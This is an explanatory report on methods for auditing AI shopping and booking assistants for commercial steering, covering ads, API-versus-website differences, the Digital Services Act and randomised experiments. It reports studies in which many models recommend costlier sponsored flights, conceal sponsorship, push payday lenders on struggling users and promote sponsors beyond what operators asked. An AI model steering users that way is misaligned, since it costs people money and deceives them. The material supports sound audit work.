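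Some commercial content never appears on the screen in its original form. *Ads for Agents* (2026) deals with ads in tool results, which the model reads before it answers. An auditor can photograph ChatGPT's ads, which appear below the answer. When an ad is in a tool result, she may see only a recommendation that the ad helped produce, so she needs a record of what the tool returned.

An auditor can learn a little more than the screen shows by recording the data that her browser sends and receives. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues did this with 20 chatbots for *Tracking Conversations* (2026) and found that advertising services received requests from 12 of them and analytics services from 17. These recordings show who gets data about a visit, but not whether the data affects any answer. They also miss some recipients. For example, ChatGPT's site sent data to its own domain in the format of two outside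 analytics services, and a browser can't show where the data went from there.

### The same shopping questions through five channels

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested how much the channel matters. They put the same questions to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, each through its website and its API, and to Google Search, where they recorded the AI Overviews. To find questions from real people, they searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests for buying advice and confirmed 2,528 by hand. From these they chose 117 about physical products, leaving out very specific requests and those that named a place. They kept the original spelling, and the median question was eight words long.

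In September 2026 they sent each question three times through each channel, typically about two hours apart, from home internet addresses in the Netherlands. They used a fresh browser without logging in for every visit to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, so no earlier conversation could affect the answer. They sent the same question to the API a median of 0.17 seconds after capturing each website's answer. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google Search, where only 134 of 351 searches returned a usable AI Overview.

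On the three consumer interfaces, 700 answers recommended at least one product or brand. Among these, 79% of ChatGPT's answers included a first-person preference such as "my pick would be", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

A language model did this labelling, and the researchers compared its labels with those that three people had agreed on for 56 of the answers. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the first-person label scored 0.78 and the "best" label 0.70. Labels of that quality can support a gap between 79% and 7%, but the difference between 43% and 48% is too small to support a strong conclusion.

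An agent can say "my pick" about the product that suits the user best, so a first-person preference isn't evidence of steering. Such wording may still affect how readily people follow the advice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier work in which humanlike design increased trust and the intention to buy, but they didn't test this on shoppers.

To compare lists of products or sources, they used the Jaccard overlap:

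J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two lists is the number of items that appear in both, divided by the number of different items across the two. Suppose one answer cites TechRadar, Tom's Guide and Reddit, and another cites TechRadar, PCMag and YouTube. They share one site out of five, so the overlap is 20%, although a third of each list is the same. If they shared two sites, the overlap would be two out of four, or 50%. A single different item can therefore lower the overlap between short lists a lot, and a low figure is easy to misread.

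When the researchers repeated a question, the two sets of recommended products overlapped on average by 17.8% for ChatGPT, 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. A screenshot of ChatGPT recommending a partner's phone is therefore weak evidence, because the next answer might well have named another phone.

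The websites ChatGPT cited also changed between requests. Asking each question once produced an average of 2.65 different websites, and asking it three times produced 5.56. Three requests were enough to show that the sources vary, but the total was still rising, so they were too few to list every website a shopper might see.

### When the API gives a different picture

When asked the same question at almost the same moment, ChatGPT's website and API had on average only 12.0% of their source domains (whole websites, such as reddit.com) in common. For Gemini, the average was 14.8%. The paired answers had no domains in common in 60.9% of cases for ChatGPT and 43.4% for Gemini.

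Some of this difference is ordinary variation, because a website's answers also differ from one request to the next. Two answers from the ChatGPT website to the same question shared 26.0% of their domains, and two from the Gemini website shared 29.8%. An API answer and a website answer overlapped about half as much. Changes on the web can hardly explain that gap, because the API request followed the website request within a fraction of a second, while the repeated website requests were hours apart.

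The types of sources also differed. Manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com and asus.com appeared more often through ChatGPT's API, while review sites such as TechRadar appeared more often on its website. YouTube was 44.4 percentage points more likely to appear through Gemini's API than on its website. Someone who audited ChatGPT only through its API might report that it relies heavily on manufacturers when it advises shoppers, and would overstate how much of that material shoppers see.

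Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues can't say what causes the difference. The two channels may use different models, settings or search tools. The ChatGPT website didn't show which model was answering. When asked, it named GPT-5.6 Luna, the model the researchers used through the API, but they couldn't verify that. They compared only the sources across the two channels, so the audit doesn't show how often the API would have recommended a different product.

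An auditor can learn more about what an agent left out from ChatGPT's API than from its website. The API reports both the pages that the search returned and the pages that the answer cites, while the website shows only the cited pages. On average, the search returned about 37 pages and the answer cited about three. Gemini's API doesn't provide the full list, and even a full list can't show which pages influenced the recommendation.

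An auditor who uses only the API should therefore present her results as findings about the API. The API is still useful for tests that vary one factor at a time, because she can hold the model and settings fixed. If she finds an effect there, she can repeat a smaller version of the test on the website. Before doing so, she should send the website the same question many times to learn how much its answers vary.

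The audit covers mostly English questions about physical products, from one country, at one time. For studying commercial influence, a more important limitation is that the researchers didn't log in to ChatGPT. Their visits had no user history and probably no ads, since OpenAI limited its ad test to logged-in users. That made the comparisons cleaner, but the audit can't show whether ads affect the answers beside them.

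### Who sees ads on ChatGPT

An auditor who wants to see ads needs accounts. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026), Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts for simulated users, which researchers call "sock puppets". According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts used neighbourhood characteristics to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) write in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* that the analysis covered the free and low-cost tiers.

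That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, but the rate depends heavily on what people ask. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the study as finding ads in 10% to 14% of sessions requesting product recommendations. Mint's *Why your AI assistant is suddenly selling to you* reported in June that the data company Similarweb estimated that ads appeared in only about 1% of all ChatGPT conversations. A rate from researchers' prompts isn't comparable to one from all users' conversations, so an auditor should always report which questions produced the figure.

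Short test conversations can also miss ads. Similarweb estimates that fewer than half of ChatGPT's ads appear with the first response, and nearly a third appear after the tenth turn. In Google's AI Mode, 98.5% appear with the first response. An audit that asks only one question per conversation would therefore miss most of ChatGPT's ads but few of AI Mode's.

Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads, across racial groups. For every additional $1,000 in median household income, the odds of an ad were multiplied by 0.98, which compounds over larger income differences. If an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 sees an ad in 10% of conversations (odds of 1 to 9), the odds for an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36, times as high. That account would see an ad in about 4% of conversations.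 This example assumes that the pattern holds across the whole range. Because 0.98 is rounded, the result could be between 3% and 5%.

The researchers found no statistically significant link between race and ads, but they cautioned that their sample was too small for firm conclusions about race. They also cannot say why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different conversations, so the result does not prove that OpenAI targets people on low incomes.

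They also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers and generally promoted an advertiser rather than a particular product. This is outside evidence for what OpenAI says about where it places ads, but it doesn't test OpenAI's other claim, that the ads don't influence the answers.

With sock puppets, an auditor can change a user's income and keep everything else the same, which she can't do with real people. But a new account lacks the years of habits and searches that an advertiser might use. Donated histories from real users would show whether the same pattern appears outside the simulation.

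### AI helpers and independent judgment

Typing 127,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so auditors use AI agents to send the questions and, increasingly, to write them and assess the answers. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied how this affects human auditors. They built a system for testing shopping assistants, with a separate AI agent for each kind of task. One suggests questions that might provoke a harmful or misleading answer, another flags possible failures in the reply, and a third drafts the report. The human auditor chooses what to try, decides what counts as a failure and approves the report.

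Each of 71 auditors worked both with and without these helpers. The average success rate of their attacks (attempts to provoke a failure) rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Individual auditors also tried a wider range of attacks, though the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. The gain is large, but it only measures how well people find faults when they are looking for them, not how often ordinary shoppers encounter them.

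The helpers also took over some of the judging. Auditors frequently accepted the assessments and draft reports with little change. They may have been right to, but their agreement adds little evidence that the assessments were good, because a person who reads the software's assessment first is no longer an independent check on it. This is a serious problem for audits of influence, which depend heavily on judging whether an answer misdirected the user or pressed too hard. A second model may miss the same slant as the model it is checking.

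The shopping audit partly addressed this problem by having people decide the correct labels for a sample of answers without seeing the language model's labels. This was sensible because the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the same one that the ChatGPT website had named as its own. The check also showed that the model's judgement of whether an answer was an unranked list agreed with the human one barely better than chance, with an alpha of 0.08, and the researchers left that label out of their results. An auditor who uses AI helpers can do the same by judging a random sample before she sees their verdicts, then reporting how often they disagree with hers.

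Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such audits. Beyond a summary of failures, they wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the helpers had produced each finding, and whether a successful attack still worked after a fix. They also saw the auditing agents as systems that somebody has to maintain and test.

### The Digital Services Act

Everything so far relies on what a company happens to show outsiders. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) can force the largest services to show more. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine" under the Act, in the press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function,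 according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains that Reddit and Roblox were instead classified as very large online platforms because their users publish content to the public. The articles of the Digital Services Act separate the duties for these services, though news summaries tend to list them together.

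| Duty in the Act | Does it bind a very large search engine? |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes |
| Pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37) | Yes |
| Offer a recommender option without profiling (Article 38) | Yes, if it uses a recommender system |
| Keep a public archive of ads (Article 39) | Yes |
| Give regulators and vetted researchers access to data (Article 40) | Yes |
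| Avoid deceptive interface design (Article 25) | No, platforms only |
| Label each ad and say who paid for it (Article 26) | No, platforms only |
| Explain the main criteria behind its recommendations (Article 27) | No, platforms only |

The last three duties would apply to ChatGPT only if some part of it also counted as a platform. That gap is unfortunate here because Article 27 is the one that requires a service to tell users what determines its recommendations. It is also uncertain whether Article 38 applies. It covers search engines, but the Act defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses, and it isn't clear that a written answer from ChatGPT fits that definition.

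The yearly audit checks whether the company complies with the Act, so an auditor could approve OpenAI's risk assessment without testing whether a payment changed a recommendation. Researchers' access looks more promising, since it could in principle extend to data that outsiders can't collect. To get it, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and apply through a national regulator, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU. A study of paid steering could qualify, because the Commission's press release lists fundamental rights among those risks, and Article 34 includes a high level of consumer protection among those rights. The press release doesn't list shopping advice, however. The company can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and it seems likely to make that argument about system prompts.

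It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to its search function, and expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise. The duties clearly cover the answer if the traveller asks for a hotel and ChatGPT searches the web. OpenAI could argue that they don't cover an answer based on what the model learned in training, though she may not notice any difference.

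The ad archive would let outsiders check part of what Lurie and her co-authors had to simulate. Article 39 requires the archive to show who paid for each ad, which groups the advertiser targeted, and how many people in each country saw it. The archive wouldn't cover OpenAI's free business profiles.

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can investigate how ChatGPT works, together with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. Auditors of most other assistants still have to rely on the interface, the API and any data users donate.

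## Testing whether a factor changes the recommendation

An auditor who can question an agent and record its answers can run experiments on it. She sends pairs of requests that differ in one factor, such as a sponsor's payment, a product's place in a list or the user's income, and compares how often the agent recommends a given product. But agents also vary from run to run, favour some brands over others and may change from one day to the next when the developer updates the model. Most steps in the procedure keep the auditor from mistaking one of these for the effect of the factor being tested.

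### Building the pairs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether sponsorship affects which flight an assistant recommends. Northline now has an invented rival, Lakeshore, with similar flights. She first needs to define sponsorship narrowly, because it could mean a line in the system prompt, a label on the listing or a higher place in the search results, and an agent may respond differently to each. She picks the line in the system prompt.

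She then writes two versions of the same case that differ only in that line. One keeps the line that calls Northline a partner, and the other replaces it with a sentence of about the same length that names both airlines and mentions no partnership. This can be fairer than deleting the line, because the line also gives Northline one more mention than Lakeshore.

Next she randomises whatever else could favour one flight. She lists each flight first in half the runs and makes each airline the sponsor in half the runs. Suppose the agent recommends Northline in 70% of the runs in which Northline is the sponsor, and Lakeshore in 50% of the runs in which Lakeshore is. The agent then recommends the sponsor 60% of the time on average, ten points more than an even split, and Northline's name adds another ten points. If she had made only Northline the sponsor, she would have seen 70% and might have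 attributed all 20 points above an even split to sponsorship.

She repeats each case many times and alternates the two versions over the same hours, so that a model update or a change on the web affects both. Then she compares the two rates and reports an interval around the difference. In the earlier Northline example, the agent recommended the airline's flight in 62% of 200 runs with the line and 35% of 200 runs without it. The 95% interval is

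0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200)

or about 18 to 36 percentage points. Zero is well outside it, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But all 400 runs used one traveller and one request, and the interval describes only them. To learn what the line does to travellers in general, she needs many different requests.

Order should also be tested separately, since a product's place in a list can be the factor under study. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software in which a language model picks the better of two samples, recommends presenting each pair in both orders. The result is consistent if the same sample wins both times. An exact test then compares the number of pairs in which whichever sample was listed first won both times with the number in which whichever was listed second did.

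Suppose an agent compares 100 pairs of flights and, in 30 of them, picks a different flight when the order is reversed. If it picked the first-listed flight both times in 22 of those 30, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If the split had been 15 to 15, the test would have shown no preference for either position, even though the pick still changed in 30 pairs. The guide warns against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no bias. Some of the 30 changes may also have nothing to do with order, so the auditor should submit some pairs twice in the same order and count how often the pick changes.

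These changes are common. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a position-bias benchmark of 27 models in which even the best had an order-flip rate of 19.8%.

### How many responses a test needs

Before starting, the auditor has to decide how small an effect she wants to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of responses per group, which statisticians call an arm:

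n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the recommendation rates without and with the factor. The value of z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm she accepts, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, the probability of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, she needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 354 responses per arm. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,374 per arm, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

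The formula assumes that the responses are independent, and answers to the same question are not. If an agent strongly prefers one laptop for students, asking about student laptops three times yields less information than asking three different questions. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of times she asks each question and ρ is the within-query correlation, a measure of how alike the answers to one question are. It is 0 if repeated answers are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are always the same. With three repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2, and she needs about 708 responses per arm, or 236 questions asked three times each.

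Asking 354 different questions once each would give the same precision with half as many answers. She still needs to repeat some questions to estimate the correlation and to learn how much the answers to one question vary. The estimate of 708 is also conservative if she sends the same questions to both arms, because some of the differences between questions then cancel out.

An auditor who tests many factors is likely to find some effects that aren't real. If she runs independent tests on 20 factors that make no difference, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She can reduce this risk by writing down the main comparison before collecting any answers, and treating any other effects as tentative until she has checked them with new data.

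### ACES, a mock shop for AI agents

Pairs work well for one or two factors, but a shopping page has dozens. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, randomises them all at once. Their Agentic e-Commerce Simulator (ACES) is a mock online shop. The agent receives a request for a product such as toothpaste or a mousepad, sees eight options in two rows of four, and chooses one.

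Before each trial, the simulator shuffles the products' positions and changes their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. It also adds tags at random, which mark products as sponsored, as the shop's "Overall Pick" or as low in stock. On a real site, a product with an "Overall Pick" tag is probably better than its neighbours, so nobody could tell whether an agent chose it for the tag or for its quality. In ACES, good and bad products are equally likely to get the tag, so if agents choose products more often when they have it, the increase is due to the tag.

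The main results come from three models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each. To separate the factors, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives product j in trial i a score, or utility:

U = β(position) + β(tags) + β(price) × ln(price) + β(reviews) × ln(reviews) + β(rating) × rating + θ + ε

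Each β is a weight estimated from the agent's choices. The table explains the terms, with the estimates for GPT-4.1.

| Term | Meaning | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The value of a given row and column on the page | About 1.1 for the first row over the second |
| Sponsored tag | Added if the product carries the tag | −0.248 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | Added if the product carries the tag | 0.802 |
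| Scarcity tag | Added if the product carries the tag | −0.105, too close to zero to count |
| ln(price) | The logarithm of the price, so that a doubling matters equally for cheap and dear goods | −1.612 |
| ln(reviews) | The logarithm of the number of reviews | 0.739 |
| Rating | The average number of stars | 8.300 |
| θ | Whatever else the agent likes or dislikes about this product, including its brand and title | One value per product |
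| ε | Random variation from trial to trial | Not estimated |

The model then turns scores into probabilities. If V is the score without ε, the probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(V of j) / Σ exp(V of k), summed over all eight products k

Adding an amount to one product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by the exponential of that amount. For example, a product that GPT-4.1 chooses 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The "Overall Pick" tag multiplies those odds by exp(0.802), or 2.23, which raises the product's share of choices to 19.9%. The same tag raises a 10% share to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

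The model can also isolate the effect of position. If all eight products are identical, every term cancels except row and column, and an agent without a position bias would choose each product 12.5% of the time. For GPT-4.1, Allouah and colleagues calculate that moving a product from the second row to the first roughly offsets a doubling of its price. With a price weight of −1.612, the move adds about 1.1 units of utility (1.612 × ln 2), which makes GPT-4.1 about three times as likely to choose a product in the first row as the one below it. The first row therefore gets about three-quarters of all choices.

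If columns made no difference, the top-left product would get a quarter of that, or 19%. But the published coefficients also favour the left-hand column, which brings the top-left product's share to about 37%, three times the share expected by chance.

The favoured position differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4 most often chooses products in the middle of the top row. If it chooses a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom-right corner, it chooses the same product about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. Moving the product to the top-left corner produces only half that gain. A shop that knew which model its visitors used could sell the best position for that model. An auditor who tested only a model that favours the top left, and reported that "agents prefer the top left", would be wrong about Claude Sonnet 4.

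#### What the other terms show

All three models prefer cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would, but to very different degrees. An extra tenth of a star raises a product's share of sales from 10% to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20.3% with GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, a seller could charge 67% more for a product rated a tenth of a star higher without losing sales, though few shoppers would pay that much more for 4.6 stars instead of 4.5.

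The sponsored tag lowers a 10% share to about 8% or 9%, depending on the model. Advertising can still work on agents, because sponsors usually pay for a better position as well as receiving the tag. For GPT-4.1, moving to the first row adds about 1.1 to the log-odds of being chosen and the tag subtracts about 0.25, so the product's share would rise from 10% to around 21%. An audit of the tag alone would miss the larger effect of position.

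In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products' positions but kept prices, ratings and descriptions the same, to see which products each agent preferred. Agents often concentrated their choices on a few products and never chose some others. The favourites differed between models, and sales could shift between products when a newer version of the same model was used. A seller could therefore lose most of its customers without any change to its product, its price or the shop.

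Sellers can also respond by changing their product descriptions. For each category, the researchers recorded an agent's choices over 200 trials and picked one product at random from those with any sales. A second model, acting for the seller, received a screenshot, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and suggested a new description. Its instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then reran the same 200 shuffles with only the description changed, which makes this a paired test.

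The new description raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of category and model. In the rest the gains were large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for an iPhone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An auditor who tested only two or three products could easily have concluded that descriptions don't matter.

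#### How far the position bias extends

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list to test whether the position bias came from how the models read an image of a web page. The bias persisted, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favouring the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favouring the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained.

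In a later poster with the same title as the main study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again reported that position effects differ between models, that a sponsored tag lowers a product's chances and that the shop's endorsement raises them. Position effects persisted even though agents had improved over time on simple tasks with one clearly best product, so poor shopping ability doesn't fully explain them.

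More recent evidence suggests that the bias depends partly on settings. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. Position affected the agents' final choices mostly at lower levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Some models penalised products in the middle of the list, and more reasoning effort reduced that penalty in each of them. Wadi and Ma suggest that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when people delegate the search. The two studies are easier to reconcile if position bias depends on both the model and its settings. A company that lowers its assistant's reasoning effort to save money could bring the bias back without changing the model, so an audit should state the reasoning effort along with the model's name.

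ACES also leaves out much of real shopping. According to Allouah and colleagues, the agent can't read individual reviews, scroll or go back, has no information about the shopper's history, and states what it would buy instead of clicking. The logit model also assumes that a ninth product would take customers from the other eight in proportion to their shares, whereas a near-copy of one toothpaste would mostly take customers from that toothpaste. The coefficients describe how the agents weighed what was on this page, and are a poor guide to sales in a shop with a different selection.

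### Sponsored flights and conflicts of interest

The agents in ACES had no reason to favour the sponsor, because they were shopping for the customer and the tag was just another fact about a product. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied agents with a conflict of interest, where the best answer for the user isn't the best one for the company operating the agent. Ryan Liu told Yashee of the Indian Express that older advertising systems followed the company's orders, whereas a chatbot has some freedom in what it says.

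The study sets out seven scenarios: recommending a more expensive sponsored product, mentioning a sponsor unasked, praising the sponsor more than its rival, hiding its price, hiding the sponsorship, sending people to a paid service they don't need, and recommending one likely to harm them. The figures below are from the April 2026 version, whose newest models date from late 2025.

In the main task, the model acts as a booking assistant. Its system prompt identifies some airlines as sponsors and includes a suggestion, but not an order, to favour them. A user then asks for a flight, and two are available. The sponsored one costs almost twice as much as the other and is no better. Wu and colleagues shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so a preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the result. They also varied the user's apparent income and whether the model reasoned before answering.

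Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases. Half is a convenient but lenient threshold, since an agent that worked only for the traveller would hardly ever recommend paying double for no added benefit. A model that recommends the sponsored flight 40% of the time falls below this threshold but still costs many travellers money.

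#### Income

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. Liu told Yashee that Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 74% and 27%, though the study's results section gives 0% for its poorer users. Reasoning widened the average gap by raising the rate for richer users by 17.5 points and lowering it for poorer users by 9 points, although the decrease was within the margin of error.

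The gap may show a kind of consideration. To examine this, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission directly, and fitted a logit model to each agent's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The agent's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight is α. The weight β measures how much the agent responds to the user's loss, and γ how much it responds to the company's gain. Suppose the fares are $300 and $580. The extra $280 is 28% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but 0.28% for someone with $100,000, so an agent with a high β would recommend the sponsored flight to the richer traveller far more often.

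Most agents responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission. Most also had moderate to high baselines, and Wu and colleagues caution that an agent that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to respond to a bigger commission. The result fits an agent that tries not to overcharge people who can't afford it, but the richer traveller also asked for help and paid double for the same flight. Liu told Yashee he worried that everyone would end up pretending to be poor to get a better deal.

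The models also didn't always account for poorer users' budgets. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When users couldn't afford either ticket, the rate rose to 31.5%, even though the purchase would have left them deeper in debt. Liu added that in some settings models treated poorer users worse than richer ones.

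#### Unwanted offers and missing labels

In another task, the user asks for a specific airline that isn't a sponsor. The agent can book the flight or first bring up a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast brought one up every time, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in about 94% of cases.

A language model, GPT-4o, then judged the answers and found slanted descriptions but no false statements about fares, durations or stopovers. The airlines swapped roles at random, so the sponsored flight could deserve the better description at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast gave it the better description in about 95% of the cases where it mentioned the flight, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

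When the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they hid its price 21% of the time on average, mostly because of the weaker models. 65% of the time, they didn't say that the flight was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. A single score for "commercial bias" would not show the difference between these two behaviors.

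These rates cover only the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight. To find how often users received an unlabelled offer, an auditor has to multiply each rate by the share of conversations in which the model mentioned the flight. For poorer users, GPT-5.1 with reasoning mentioned the sponsored flight in 94% of conversations and left out the sponsorship in 84% of those, which gives an unlabelled offer in 79% of all conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the flight every time but left out the sponsorship in only 38% of conversations, so it made unlabelled offers about half as often as GPT-5.1.

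Two further tasks did not involve flights. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, every model attempted it, but all except the GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick also promoted a sponsored study service. When users in financial trouble asked for help, all but one of the models recommended a sponsored payday lender more than 60% of the time, according to Liu. He said the models had information about the danger of payday loans, which are short-term loans with very high interest rates.

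The researchers wrote the prompts and simulated the whole setting, with no real sponsors or travellers. The study shows what these models do when an operator tells them about a sponsor. An operator that keeps its ads hidden from the model, as OpenAI says it does, would not create this conflict. The study is most useful for judging whether a model can be trusted to protect users if an operator does create the conflict, and most of these models could not be.

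### Reasons to distrust a clean result

An auditor can follow the whole procedure and still misread what she has measured.

**The comparison isn't neutral.** The 35% baseline for Northline could already have included a bias, and the same problem arises with real brands. In 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, asked leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories. In 28, every model had the same dominant favourite. When asked which coding agent to use, Anthropic's models leaned towards Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's towards OpenAI's Codex without being told to, although some GPT models recommended Claude.

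If an agent already favours its own maker's product, a payment that raises a rival's share of its recommendations from 10% to 30% may bring those recommendations closer to what a fair comparison would give. Testing with invented brands avoids this existing bias but doesn't show how the agent treats real brands. It is safer to report the recommendation rate beside several comparisons, such as the same agent without the factor, a random pick and the best option by the user's own criteria.

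**Wording can produce or hide an effect.** Wu and colleagues reworded their system prompt in two other ways without changing its meaning, and found no significant difference in how often the models recommended the sponsor. But they compared averages, so an increase in one model could have cancelled out a decrease in another. Changing the prompt's meaning had larger effects, and not always the intended ones. When the researchers told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. An auditor who tries one wording of a safeguard on one model can't assume that it works, or even that it does no harm. She should write several versions of each prompt before the test and treat them as part of the sample, as she does with the questions.

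**The model may change during the test.** If the auditor collects the sponsored answers on Monday and the others on Thursday, an update on Wednesday can create a difference or erase one. Alternating the two versions protects the comparison, but the conclusion may still be out of date when she publishes it. Whether she uses the API or the app, she can send the same small set of questions every day. If the answers shift, she has a reason to repeat the main test.

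The hardest problem in the flight study is working out why a model favours a sponsor after its operator suggests doing so. The model may give too little weight to the user's interests, or it may just be following instructions. Developers train models to follow the operator's system prompt, and most of what operators ask for is legitimate. The traveller pays double under either explanation, but each supports a different conclusion about the model.

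One way to test whether a model favours the sponsor out of obedience is to give it the opposite instruction. A model that favours the sponsor when told to serve the company, and the traveller when told to serve the traveller, is mainly obedient. Many of the models in the study behaved roughly like this, although they often stopped well short of serving only the traveller. Obedience can't explain the results for GPT-5.1, which recommended the sponsor more often even when told to put the traveller first. It also can't explain the results for Claude 4.5 Opus, which without extended reasoning recommended the sponsor much less often under every instruction, including the one to serve the company.

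An auditor can also check whether a model goes further than its instructions. In the maths task, the system prompt encouraged the models to promote a study service only when the user needed it. The models could solve the problems themselves, so those that advertised the service did more for the sponsor than the operator had asked.

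## Auditing what the agent shows, leaves out and asks

Suppose an assistant never queries the booking service that lists flights from Lakeshore, Northline's only rival. An auditor switches Northline's sponsorship on and off, and the assistant recommends Northline every time in both versions. The auditor might report that nothing is steering the traveller, even though the traveller never sees Lakeshore's flights and so can't choose them.

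The assistant also decides the order in which a person sees her options, how much it says about each, what it asks her and when it contacts her. The auditor can measure each of these decisions and compare it with a baseline.

| What the agent decides | What the auditor can measure |
|---|---|
| Selection | The share of runs in which each option appears |
| Order | Exposure, which weights each appearance by its position |
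| Emphasis | The share of the description that each option gets, and how much of it concerns the user's own criteria |
| Omission | The share of runs in which the option best on the user's own criteria is absent |
| Questions | The share of conversations that cover every attribute on which the leading options differ |
| Suggested next steps | The share of suggestions that lead to a sponsor or to the operator's own services |
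| Timing of unprompted messages | Messages per week, the share tied to something the user asked for, and the change after she refuses |

### Exposure, emphasis and omission

An agent can list the same five flights whether or not an airline pays, and still favour the payer by moving its flight up the list. To detect this, the auditor gives each appearance a weight that falls with its position. Search engineers often use this one when they score a page of results:

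w(rank) = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

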